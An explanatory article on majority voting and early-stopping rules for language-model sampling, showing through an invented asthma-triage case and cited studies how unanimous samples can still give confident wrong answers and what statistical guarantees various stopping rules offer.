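# When language models agree on a wrong answer: stopping at agreement in safety-critical uses, and how the errors can be caught

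## Why systems sample repeatedly, and what their agreement is taken to mean

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Many systems run a question through the model several times and return the most common answer. To save computation, some stop as soon as the answers agree. Repeated sampling raises accuracy on many tasks, but the answers can also agree because the model keeps producing the same wrong one.

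Take a triage assistant, a program that tells patients how urgently they need care. A 36-year-old with asthma writes that they are wheezing and have used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. This patient should go to an emergency department, but the assistant's model recommends seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The assistant samples the model three more times and gets the same recommendation each time. This agreement satisfies its stopping rule, which determines after each sample whether to draw another, so the assistant sends the advice and records a confidence of 97%.

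The assistant is invented, but the case and the advice come from a real test. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave this description to OpenAI's consumer health service in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and sex and added details such as a relative playing down the symptoms. In 15 of the 16, the service recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. These were not identical repeats, but if a model gave that answer with a probability of 15 in 16 on every attempt, four attempts would all return it 77% of the time.

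### Sampling and temperature

At each step, a language model assigns a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors high-scoring tokens. If token i has score z_i, its probability at temperature T is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of that expression over all tokens. Two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1 have about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the software takes the top token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

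Most current systems have the model write out some reasoning before it answers. Many different chains of reasoning end in the same answer, and the probability of that answer is the sum of their probabilities. For a fixed model, prompt and temperature, each question therefore has a distribution of answers. In the asthma case, it might be 90% for a visit within two days and 10% for the emergency department. The most probable answer is called the modal answer, and it would be the most frequent one if sampling went on without limit. Systems estimate the distribution by sampling repeatedly, because it can't be read directly from the model.

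### Majority voting and stopping rules

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the voting method that later systems build on. The method samples many chains of reasoning independently, discards the reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they vary, agree on an answer more often than incorrect ones do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method works only when a program can match and count the answers, as it can with numbers or a choice among four triage levels.

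Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its chain of reasoning. Using the raw probability lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 59.9%. Adjusting the probability for the length of the chain gave 74.1%, almost the same as the plain vote, because the adjusted probabilities were all close together. This was an early hint that the model's own probabilities would not distinguish good answers from bad ones.

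A correct answer can win the vote even when most samples are wrong, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer. Suppose it has a probability of 30% and seven wrong answers have 10% each. One sample is usually wrong, but a vote over many samples is almost always right. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses much the same example to explain why voting works. If one wrong answer instead has a probability of 40% and the others share the remaining 30%, a single sample is right as often as before, but a vote over many samples is almost always wrong.

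Wrong answers may scatter less in models that reason at length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on, though the models also made fewer errors.

Forty samples cost roughly forty times as much as one, and on easy questions most of them are wasted. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) calculates that if nine of the first ten answers match, the leading answer has a better than 99% chance of still leading after 40 samples. The paper's method, Adaptive-Consistency, therefore uses the Beta stopping rule to update the probability that the leading answer is really ahead of the runner-up after every sample, and stops when that probability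 passes 95%. If all the samples agree, the probability is 15/16 (94%) after three samples and 31/32 (97%) after four, which is where the triage assistant's 97% comes from.

Across 17 datasets and three models, Aggarwal and colleagues' method used on average 3.3 times fewer samples than the fixed vote and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. Newer tests also show large savings. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) reports that a rule based on the size of the lead, with a cap of nine samples, matched the accuracy of a 17-sample vote on GSM8K with 21% of the tokens. But such comparisons use the full vote as the standard, and a rule that reproduces the full vote with fewer samples also reproduces its mistakes. Aggarwal and colleagues expected their method to fail wherever self-consistency does.

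A second use of agreement is to decide when to stop a reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens before answering. The system follows a single chain of reasoning and interrupts it at intervals with an answer query, a short added prompt such as "Final Answer:", to make the model state its current answer. When several successive answers match, the system stops the reasoning. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, point out that these answers are not independent votes. Each is based on a longer stretch of the same text, so their agreement shows only that one line of reasoning has not yet led to a different answer.

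### Three kinds of confidence

The assistant's 97% estimates the probability that the leading answer is the model's modal (most likely) answer. It is calculated from the votes and uses no information about asthma. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes the same trade-off, in which drawing more samples gives a more reliable estimate of the model's most likely answer. The paper also notes that the Adaptive-Consistency threshold does not necessarily limit the chance that some other answer is the modal one, so the 97% is approximate even as an estimate of that probability.

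Sampling alone cannot establish how likely an answer is to be correct. Someone has to compare answers with the truth. Suppose a hospital reviews 200 past cases in which the assistant's four samples agreed and finds the advice right in 170. A unanimous answer in similar cases should then be given 85% confidence, whatever figure the stopping rule reports. Agreement and accuracy do tend to rise together, but only loosely. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the agreement rate, the share of samples that give the most frequent answer, with whether that answer was right. Across twelve combinations of model, benchmark and setting, the correlation was always positive but never above 0.6, so accepting every high-agreement answer would still let many wrong ones through.

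A model can also state its confidence in words, but a phrase like "95% sure" is itself generated text and need not match either of the other figures. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers presented as a user's.

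Part of the problem may be how models report their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a fairly accurate signal of correctness in models' internal activations, but this signal had almost no geometric relation to the confidence the models stated. A model's activations may therefore contain better information than its stated percentage, but a system that records only the percentage cannot use it.

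### Calibration and AUROC

One way researchers judge a confidence score is by its calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at other confidence levels. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 at 60%, of which 35 are right. It is overconfident by ten percentage points in the first group and underconfident by ten in the second. These errors cancel in the overall averages, so its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%. The expected calibration error averages the sizes of the gaps without letting them cancel, and here it is 0.10. The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

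This pattern of errors in opposite directions occurs in practice. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, and underconfident on the easiest. A reasonably accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished four-option questions to 15 commercial models, all since superseded. Five had worse Brier scores than a guesser who picks at random and states 25% confidence each time.

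AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector ranks wrong answers above right ones. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They form six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and the wrong answer has the higher score in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value below 0.5 means right answers tend to be scored as more suspect than wrong ones, which can happen even if the detector hasn't changed. In Althoubi's experiments, a higher probability assigned by a model to its answer predicted correctness with reasoning off and error with reasoning on.

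A model can have perfect calibration and still have an AUROC of 0.5. This happens if it is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every answer, because all its scores are tied and AUROC counts each tie as half. The same problem affects detectors that use disagreement among samples to flag suspect answers. All unanimous answers get the same score, right or wrong, so the detector's AUROC among those answers is exactly 0.5.

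### Three routes to a wrong answer

When a model's most common answer is wrong, a system that stops at agreement can return that answer, and more sampling makes the error more likely. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, a single sample is right 40% of the time, a nine-sample vote 27% and a 25-sample vote 15%. Li and Long call voting a "mode amplifier" and prove that the chance of getting the right answer in such cases shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. These cases are exceptions to the textbook rule, repeated in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, that accuracy always improves with more samples.

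Such questions were common for the two models that Li and Long tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. With nine samples per problem, gpt-4.1-mini gave a particular wrong answer more often than the right one on 28.4% of the problems, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 27.2%. On 6.6% of problems, each model gave the right answer at least once but gave a wrong answer more often. Both are small, older models, and stronger ones would have fewer such problems.

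A system whose modal answer is right can also stop on a wrong one if its early samples are unlucky. If the odds above are reversed, so that the right answer has 60% and the wrong one 40%, the first four samples are all wrong about 2.6% of the time. The Beta stopping rule then ends the sampling. The first four are all right 13% of the time, and sampling ends there too. So when sampling on such questions stops at the fourth sample, it stops on the wrong answer about one time in six, with a reported confidence of 97%. This is a premature stop, meaning that further sampling would have replaced the answer. A stricter threshold makes premature stops rarer.

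When a system uses a single chain of reasoning, it may stop the model before the model corrects itself. In an example from the same mathematics benchmark, Mo and colleagues queried a small reasoning model every 64 tokens, and it gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row. A rule requiring three matching readings would have stopped at token 256 and returned 37. When allowed to continue, the same chain reached the correct answer, 46. This is also a premature stop, but the solution is to let the reasoning continue. Drawing more samples would not help if the system cut each of them off at the same early point.

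### Why nobody notices

The system does not malfunction in any of these cases. It raises no error message, and the log of a unanimous wrong answer looks the same as the log of an easy question answered correctly. Early stopping also removes evidence that might have revealed the error. When the first few samples happen to agree on a wrong answer, the system saves money by not drawing the later samples that would have disagreed. It can also interrupt a chain of reasoning before the model writes the sentence in which it would have corrected itself.

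Asking a model again does not help when its most common answer is wrong. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave 50 cases to six current systems three times each. One of them, the Chinese health assistant AQ, chose the same level of urgency all three times in 48 cases, yet 17 of its 150 answers were wrong. The two cases with mixed answers can account for at most six of those errors, so AQ must have repeated the same wrong level three times in at least four cases. Most of its errors were on the cautious side. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 respiratory questions to ChatGPT-5.5 twice. Its two answers were clinically consistent for 94% of the questions, but physicians judged only 88% of its first answers acceptable.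 Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Too Consistent to Detect* that self-consistent errors, in which every sample repeats the same wrong answer, stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow, so larger models may not remove the problem.

Patients cannot easily tell from the wording of an answer whether its reassurance is sound. When the asthma case included test results, ChatGPT Health noted the raised carbon dioxide, correctly called it an early sign of poor ventilation, and then explained it away. Given only the symptoms, it described the attack as "not clearly life-threatening right now". The company that runs the assistant may never learn of such an error, because a patient who gets worse at home goes to a hospital, and the hospital has no routine reason to tell the company.

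## What the mathematics of stopping rules guarantees

The triage assistant sent its advice after four matching answers because its stopping rule had calculated a 97% probability that this was the answer the model gives most often. That probability can be wrong, because the rule checks the votes after every sample and stops the first time the probability is high enough. Statisticians have since designed rules whose error rates hold however often the system checks. Their guarantees also apply only to which answer the model gives most often, so an answer can pass all of these tests and still be wrong.

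### How the Beta rule works

Adaptive-Consistency, the 2023 method that introduced the Beta rule, draws one sample at a time and counts the votes. The leading answer has v1 votes and the runner-up has v2. Using only these two counts, the rule estimates q, the leader's share of the two answers' combined probability. Before any votes, it treats all values of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The votes then give each value a weight of q^v1 × (1 − q)^v2, which produces a Beta(v1 + 1, v2 + 1) distribution. The rule stops when at least 95% of the total weight lies above one half. If that never happens, it stops at 40 samples and returns the leader.

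The result can be calculated by hand, as it equals the chance that v1 + v2 + 1 tosses of a fair coin give no more than v1 heads. After n matching answers and no others, this fails only if all n + 1 tosses are heads, so the probability is 1 − 0.5^(n+1), which first passes 95% at four answers. One dissenting vote raises the number of votes required for the leading answer to six, two raise it to eight, and three to nine.

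Aggarwal and colleagues first tried a version that compared the leader with all its rivals at once, but it was slow to compute and the two-answer version performed about as well. They also adapted the method to computer programs, which can be equally correct even when their text differs. The system runs each program on a set of test inputs, calculates the probability separately for the outputs on each input, and stops when the geometric mean of these probabilities passes the threshold.

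The stopping rule used 3.3 times fewer samples than the full vote on average, but the saving varied widely. GPT-3.5-turbo needed an average of 10 samples per question instead of the full vote's 40, while the weaker Vicuna-13B needed almost 22. On mathematics, accuracy was 73.2% with the full vote and 73.1% with the stopping rule, so both methods got more than a quarter of the problems wrong.

On programming tasks, stopping early scored slightly higher than the full vote, 35.6% against 35.2%. This can happen because a short vote is more likely than a long one to return a correct answer that isn't the model's most frequent one. Nearly equal accuracy therefore doesn't show that the two methods gave the same answer to each question.

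### What four matching answers are worth

Suppose that every question has two possible answers, that the model gives its most frequent (modal) answer 90% of the time, and that the modal answer is right on 80% of questions. The probability that four samples all give the modal answer is 0.9^4, or 65.6%, and the probability that all four give the other answer is 0.01%. So four matching samples almost certainly give the modal answer, which is right 80% of the time.

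| Matching samples | Probability from the Beta rule | Share of unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 79.3% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.95% | 80.0% |

The second sample improves accuracy because it removes most of the cases in which the model happened to give its less likely answer. Almost none of these cases remain after the fourth sample. Further samples raise the reported probability without changing the accuracy.

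This result assumes that the model favors its wrong answers as strongly as its right ones. Suppose instead that it gives its most common answer 90% of the time when that answer is right, but only 60% of the time when it is wrong. Four matching answers in a row would then be right 95% of the time and eight would be right 99% of the time, although only 35% of questions would produce eight. Agreement would be good evidence that an answer is right, and the evidence would get stronger as more answers matched.

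How useful agreement is therefore depends on how concentrated a model's errors are. The votes on a new question cannot settle this, because a model that gives the right answer 90% of the time produces the same split of votes as one that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time. Althoubi found that wrong answers match more often when a model reasons at length, which suggests that reasoning may make agreement less useful.

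### Why checking after every sample weakens the threshold

A system can also stop on a wrong answer when the modal answer is right. If the right answer has a probability of 90% and the wrong one 10%, the first four samples are all wrong once in 10,000 attempts. The risk is higher when the probabilities are closer. At 51% and 49%, the first four samples are all wrong 5.8% of the time, which already exceeds the 5% error rate that a 95% threshold seems to allow.

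The rule then gets more chances to err. If it has not stopped at four votes to none, it can stop on the wrong answer at six to one, eight to two, nine to three and so on. Across all such sequences of votes, the chance of a wrong stop is 10.1% by the tenth sample and 14.2% by the seventeenth, with many checks still to come before the limit of 40. Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers look at the results every month and stop the first time they appear significant, because each look adds to the chance that they will appear significant by luck.

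Any rule that always stops after four matching answers will err at least 5.8% of the time when the odds are 51 to 49, so a rule that truly limits errors to 5% must wait for at least five. It must usually wait longer, because errors at later checks also count toward the limit.

The Beta rule assumes that the values of q across questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they are, its probabilities are correct on average, even with continuous checking. But real questions need not follow that pattern, and being correct on average does not prevent errors on a particular close question.

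### Rules that allow continuous checking

Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets at even odds that each new sample will match a particular answer. If that answer has a probability of one half or less, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. This follows from an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. The limit covers all the checks together, so a system can check the total after every sample, stop as soon as it reaches $20, and have at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the answer's probability is above one half. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid, and the running total is an example of an e-process.

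*Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) uses bets of this kind. A gambler who stakes half the money each time multiplies it by 1.5 after a match and by 0.5 after a miss, and passes $20 at the eighth straight match. Staking everything would pass $20 in five matches, but a single miss would lose all the money. In practice, the system splits its money over several stakes. It must also choose the answer before the counted samples begin, and in the paper it does so from a separate set of pilot samples. Reaching $20 supports the claim that the chosen answer has more than half of the model's probability, which is a stronger claim than that it is the model's most probable answer.

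**PPR-1v1**, which Anand Jain and colleagues published in 2022, tests whether the leader is the modal answer. It uses the same Beta distribution as Adaptive-Consistency but evaluates it only at q = 1/2, where the two leading answers are equally likely. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, the rule stops when the distribution's height at that point has fallen to δ/(K − 1) of its starting value. This divides the permitted error, δ, among the leader's K − 1 rivals, where K is the number of possible answers.

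After n matching answers, the remaining height is (n + 1)/2^n. At a 5% error level, the rule therefore needs eight matching answers when two different answers are possible, and ten when four are possible, as with four levels of urgency. The triage assistant would have needed six more samples. If its model recommends the 24-to-48-hour visit with probability 15/16, all ten answers would still match 52% of the time. In most of the other cases, the rule would keep sampling and stop on the same unsafe advice a little later.

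The **Martingale Majority Certificate**, a stopping rule from Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's *Certified Self-Consistency* (2025), can be used without knowing how many answers are possible. Before each draw, the system notes the current leader and runner-up. It then bets that the leader is more probable than the runner-up and, separately, that it is more probable than all the remaining answers combined. Naming the leader before the draw prevents a sample from both choosing the leader and counting as evidence for it. The system stops when both bets have reached 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. The chance of returning an answer other than the most probable one is then at most ε. With one of the paper's default settings and ε at 5%, seven further votes for an existing leader are enough. If the samples run out first, the system returns the leader but marks the case as an abstention.

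The bet against the remaining answers combined makes the test stricter than it needs to be. Suppose one answer has a probability of 40%, the runner-up has 5%, and dozens of rare answers share the other 55%. The leader is clearly the most likely answer, yet the probability that the rule ever certifies it is at most the permitted error rate. Open-ended questions often produce answers scattered like this.

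Valid rules also need far more samples when the two leading answers have similar probabilities. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan estimate the number as 2(p1 + p2)/(p1 − p2)² × log(1/ε), where p1 and p2 are those probabilities and ε is the error level. At a 5% error level, this gives about 9 samples for a 90–10 split, 150 for 60–40, and 15,000 for 51–49. A system with a realistic limit on samples will therefore abstain on most close questions, which is useful because abstaining reveals doubt that a forced vote would hide. But if a wrong answer has a probability of 90%, the rule accepts it after about nine samples with no sign of doubt.

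The savings are therefore modest. On the MATH-500 competition problems, with a limit of 100 samples and a 10% error level, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used 75 samples on average and reached 62.2% accuracy, the same as with all 100. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used 86 or 87 and answered 36.8% of the problems correctly.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also study training that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote. In their theory, this training multiplies the odds of the model's most common answer by a constant. With a constant of about 2.7, an answer at 60% rises to 80%, and the chance that four samples all give it rises from 13% to 42%. This happens whether the answer is right or wrong, so the training would also make samples agree sooner on wrong answers.

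In the experiments, a related form of training raised the 7B model's accuracy with 100 votes from 62.2% to 85.6%, much more than the theory predicts. Raising the odds of the most likely answer cannot change which answer is most likely, so the training must have had some further effect, perhaps because it covered many problems at once while the theory describes only one.

**CITE.** In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) removed the requirement that the leader beat the other answers combined. Their rule tests whether one answer, named before sampling begins, is more probable than each other answer individually. Because the model's most probable answer may be missing from the first few samples, the system calculates the highest probability that any unseen answer could plausibly have. At a 5% error level, this is about 67% after four samples, 40% after ten and 24% after twenty. Sampling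 stops when the named answer's probability is reliably above that ceiling and a bet against the strongest visible rival has also succeeded.

In a simulation that Ota and colleagues designed to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified the modal answer in 93% of runs within 512 samples. The Martingale Majority Certificate did so in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 samples. The two methods differed little when answers were concentrated. On ER-REASON, a set of emergency-room cases, CITE certified at least 98% of Qwen3-30B's modal answers after about 12 samples on average.

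Ota and colleagues motivate their work with emergency triage, where they argue that the rate of false certification must have a firm limit. But they count a certification as false only when the certified answer is not the one the model gives most often. If a model usually underrates the severity of asthma attacks, CITE can correctly certify its usual answer even though that answer is dangerous for the patient. The paper makes this distinction and suggests combining the certificate with a separate check of correctness.

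*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) derives a rule that also works with any number of possible answers. After k samples, the rule calculates a margin of error, √(ln(2k(k + 1)/δ)/(2k)), and stops if the gap between the two leading answers' vote shares exceeds three times that margin. The gap can be at most 1, which happens when every answer matches. At a 5% error level (δ = 0.05), three times the margin is 1.002 after 52 samples and 0.994 after 53, so the rule cannot stop before the 53rd sample even if every answer matches.

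Mouzouni's experiments allowed 20 samples per question, so the certified rule would never have stopped early. They instead used a rule that can stop after nine samples but has no guarantee under continuous checking. Mouzouni concludes that certified stopping saves nothing at the sample budgets people normally use. That is true of the certified rule tested there, but its minimum of 53 samples comes from the particular inequality it uses, and other valid rules can stop sooner. PPR-1v1 can stop after eight samples when only two answers are possible, and CITE averages about 12 on concentrated answers if someone names the target in advance.

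| Rule, at a 5% error level | What it certifies | Matching samples needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Beta rule (Aggarwal and colleagues) | No fixed error rate under continuous checking | 4 |
| PPR-1v1 | The leader is the modal answer | 8 with two possible answers, 10 with four |
| Martingale Majority Certificate (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan) | The leader beats the runner-up, and beats all other answers combined | 7 after a leader exists |
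| CITE (Ota and colleagues) | An answer named in advance is the modal answer | About 12 on average in the emergency-room test |
| Certified rule (Mouzouni) | The leader is the modal answer | 53 |

None of these rules guarantees that an answer is true. Replacing the Beta rule with a valid one would reduce premature stops when the leading answers are nearly tied, but it would lead to more samples or more abstentions. It would not help the asthma patient if the model's most probable answer is wrong.

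### When the provider profits from more samples

The guarantees also assume that the provider running the model follows its announced stopping rule. Providers typically charge for each chain of reasoning they generate, which gives them a reason to continue past the point where the rule requires them to stop. Qiu and colleagues show how a provider could generate these extra chains even if it had to publish its stopping rule and the full list of answers.

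Suppose the first four answers are all A, which is enough for the Beta rule to stop. A dishonest provider draws a fifth sample anyway and gets B. It reports the sequence as A, A, A, B, A, which never reaches the rule's threshold, and keeps sampling. Two more answers of A bring the count to six against one, and the rule stops. The customer pays for seven samples when four were enough, and all seven appear necessary. The model did generate all seven answers, and the provider changed only their order.

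In tests with the Beta rule, most questions gave the provider little room to overcharge. The median number of extra samples was zero on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and between three and five on the harder AIME competition problems. A few close questions allowed hundreds or thousands, which raised the AIME averages to between 70 and 101, depending on the model. A statistical audit of a single question did not prevent overcharging, because the provider could run the same audit privately and stop just before it raised an alarm. Qiu and colleagues expect that repeated cheating would be harder to hide from an auditor who combined evidence from many questions.

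A provider that charged a flat fee per question would instead have an incentive to stop early. In both cases, the number of samples logged is weak evidence of how hard the question was.

### When samples are not independent

All these rules assume that each sample is an independent draw from the same distribution. Separate requests to an unchanged model, with the same prompt and settings, nearly meet this assumption. But some systems save computation by generating several answers from one plan. If that plan is based on a misreading of the question, every answer will contain the same mistake, and ten matching answers may result from a single error.

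Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe worked out what a betting test still guarantees when all the sampled answers branch from the same plan. The test remains valid for the claim that an answer has a majority among the continuations of that plan, but it guarantees nothing about the answers the model would have reached from other plans. Drawing more branches doesn't help, because they add information only about that plan.

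The same reasoning applies when someone uses repeated answers to a few questions as evidence about a model in general. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on AIME problems. For each problem, they took the leading answer from a pilot set, then scored new samples +1 if they matched it and −1 if they did not. The average score was −0.15, so new samples matched the pilot answer only about 42% of the time on average. Yet the betting test reached its threshold on 24% of the problems. Those results may be correct for those problems, and would mislead only a reader who took one as proof that the model is consistent on AIME problems as a whole.

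Repeated samples on the same problem had a correlation of 0.48, so 20 samples on one problem provide about as much information about the whole set of problems as one sample from each of two problems. Someone with a fixed number of samples should therefore draw one from each of as many problems as possible, if adding problems takes no extra resources. When Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe rebuilt the test to count each problem as one piece of evidence, the test no longer certified the model.

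The guarantees above do not cover the case in which each answer can depend on earlier ones without restriction. Repeated answer queries within a single chain of reasoning fall under this case, so the guarantees do not apply to a system that stops a chain when its answer stays the same.

### What a guarantee of accuracy would need

Li and Long show how to use questions with known correct answers to guarantee an upper limit on the error rate of a complete system, including its prompt, stopping rule and limit on samples. This limit applies across questions of the same kind and does not give the probability that a particular answer is wrong.

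Developers usually try several settings on the same labeled questions and keep the best. This causes a problem much like that of checking after every sample, because the best setting's score is partly due to luck. Li and Long compared 25 versions of a system running gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K, chose the best on 150 labeled problems, and calculated a standard 95% upper limit on its error rate. The error rate on the remaining problems exceeded that limit in 22.5% of their trials, compared with the expected rate of about 5%.

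Their own method corrects for the number of versions tried and lets developers stop labeling at any time. The resulting upper limits are well above the actual error rates. For a five-sample vote on GSM8K, 659 labeled problems gave a limit of 10.9%, while the error rate on new problems was 3.9%. On MATH-500, 250 labeled problems gave a limit of 47.0%, while the actual rate was 29.6%. A tighter formula would lower these limits. When developers choose among a few fixed versions, an existing alternative gives a limit of 6.7% for the GSM8K system.

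Low error rates take the most labeled examples to establish. If Li and Long's method is used to choose among four versions of a system, it takes about 4,100 labeled examples to show that a true error rate of 2% is no higher than 4%. For the triage assistant, these examples would be past cases in which clinicians had established the right level of urgency, and the patients would be of the same kinds that the assistant will be used for.

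## Experiments on how often repeated answers agree and are wrong

The stopping rules described above can establish which answer a model gives most often. How often that answer is wrong depends on the model and the questions. In one experiment, about half of the answers that a model gave at least 80% of the time were wrong. In another, with a stronger model and easier questions, at most about 1% of unanimous answers were wrong.

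### High agreement, wrong half the time

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, published by Kaihua Ding in July 2026, reports one of the larger experiments. It analyzes answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected as coursework from three OpenAI models (gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-4.1-mini and the full-sized gpt-4.1). The participants drew 50 samples for each question they tried, 265,000 in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

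Agreement correlated loosely with correctness, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. The correlation was weakest for gpt-4.1 on GPQA, where that model also had the highest average agreement, 89%. In 77% of its GPQA entries (one participant's 50 samples on one question), gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. Its most frequent answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement entries, compared with 52% of all entries, so high agreement was little help in deciding whether to trust the answer.

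| Model on GPQA | Most frequent answer right | Entries with agreement of at least 80% | Wrong among those entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

Agreement was more useful with gpt-4.1-mini, which was right in 64% of its high-agreement entries, compared with 52% of all its entries. Ding suggests that the further training a model gets after learning from text may concentrate its probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate, but the study did not test this.

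On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 answered wrongly at least 80% of the time for every participant who tried the question, even though participants wrote their own prompts. The answer key may be wrong for a few of these questions.

Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the accuracy of gpt-4.1-mini fell from 50% to 29% and that of gpt-4.1 from 46% to 39%. On only 56% of the questions did gpt-4.1 choose the same option in every ordering, regardless of where it was listed. If a system shuffled the options before each sample, answers that agreed only because of the order would start to differ.

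Ding also simulated a rule that stops sampling at consensus. It used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50 and had the same error rate as the full vote, 60.3%.

### How far the 48% figure applies to current models

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and neither it nor its smaller versions were trained to reason at length. Its high-agreement errors made up 37% of all its GPQA entries (48% of 77%). A model that gets more than 63% of the questions right cannot make that many errors, and leading models that reason at length now score well above 63%. The 48% therefore describes one older model on questions that were hard for it.

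The participants did not record the exact model versions they used, so Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. The larger model again reached 80% agreement more often, on 81% of questions against 63% for gpt-4.1-mini, but each was right on 48%. In a small test of Anthropic's models, with ten samples per question, the most consistent model was also not the most accurate. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions.

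Unanimous answers are wrong far less often on questions that are easy for the model. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, asked GPT-5 each of 1,037 questions from past law school admission tests five times. All five answers matched on 92.8% of the questions. The majority answer was wrong on only about ten questions, so at most about 1% of the unanimous answers were wrong. These tests may have been in GPT-5's training data, but it scored almost as well on 77 questions released later.

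Voting also helped GPT-5. Its first answer was wrong on about 28 of the 1,037 questions, and the five-sample vote corrected 18 of them without making any right answer wrong. Ku reports that models typically chose the same wrong option all five times on the questions they still missed. As a model improves, repeated errors may therefore become rarer but make up a larger share of the remaining errors, although Tan and colleagues did not find that they became rarer as models got larger. Shuffling the options did not significantly change GPT-5's accuracy, so the order effect may be weaker in models that reason.

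### Five ways of counting the votes

If the majority is often wrong, a different way of combining the answers might find the right one. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on yes-or-no questions whose answers a program cannot check. Five open models (Gemma-3-4B, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B) each answered every question 25 times at a temperature of 0.7 and 25 times at 1.0. The researchers also pooled the five models' answers into votes of 125 answers each.

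They compared five rules:

- Majority vote returns the most frequent answer.
- Highest confidence returns the answer with the highest stated confidence.
- Confidence weighting counts each vote in proportion to its stated confidence.
- Prediction weighting gives more weight to answers that the model expects to be popular.
- Surprisingly Popular returns the answer that gets more votes than the respondents predicted.

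The last rule can overturn a majority. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 20% know it is Harrisburg. The first group expects 95% of people to say Philadelphia and the second expects 80%, so the average prediction is 92%. Philadelphia gets 80% of the votes, less than predicted, so the rule rejects it. The rule works only when an informed minority also knows that most people will get the question wrong.

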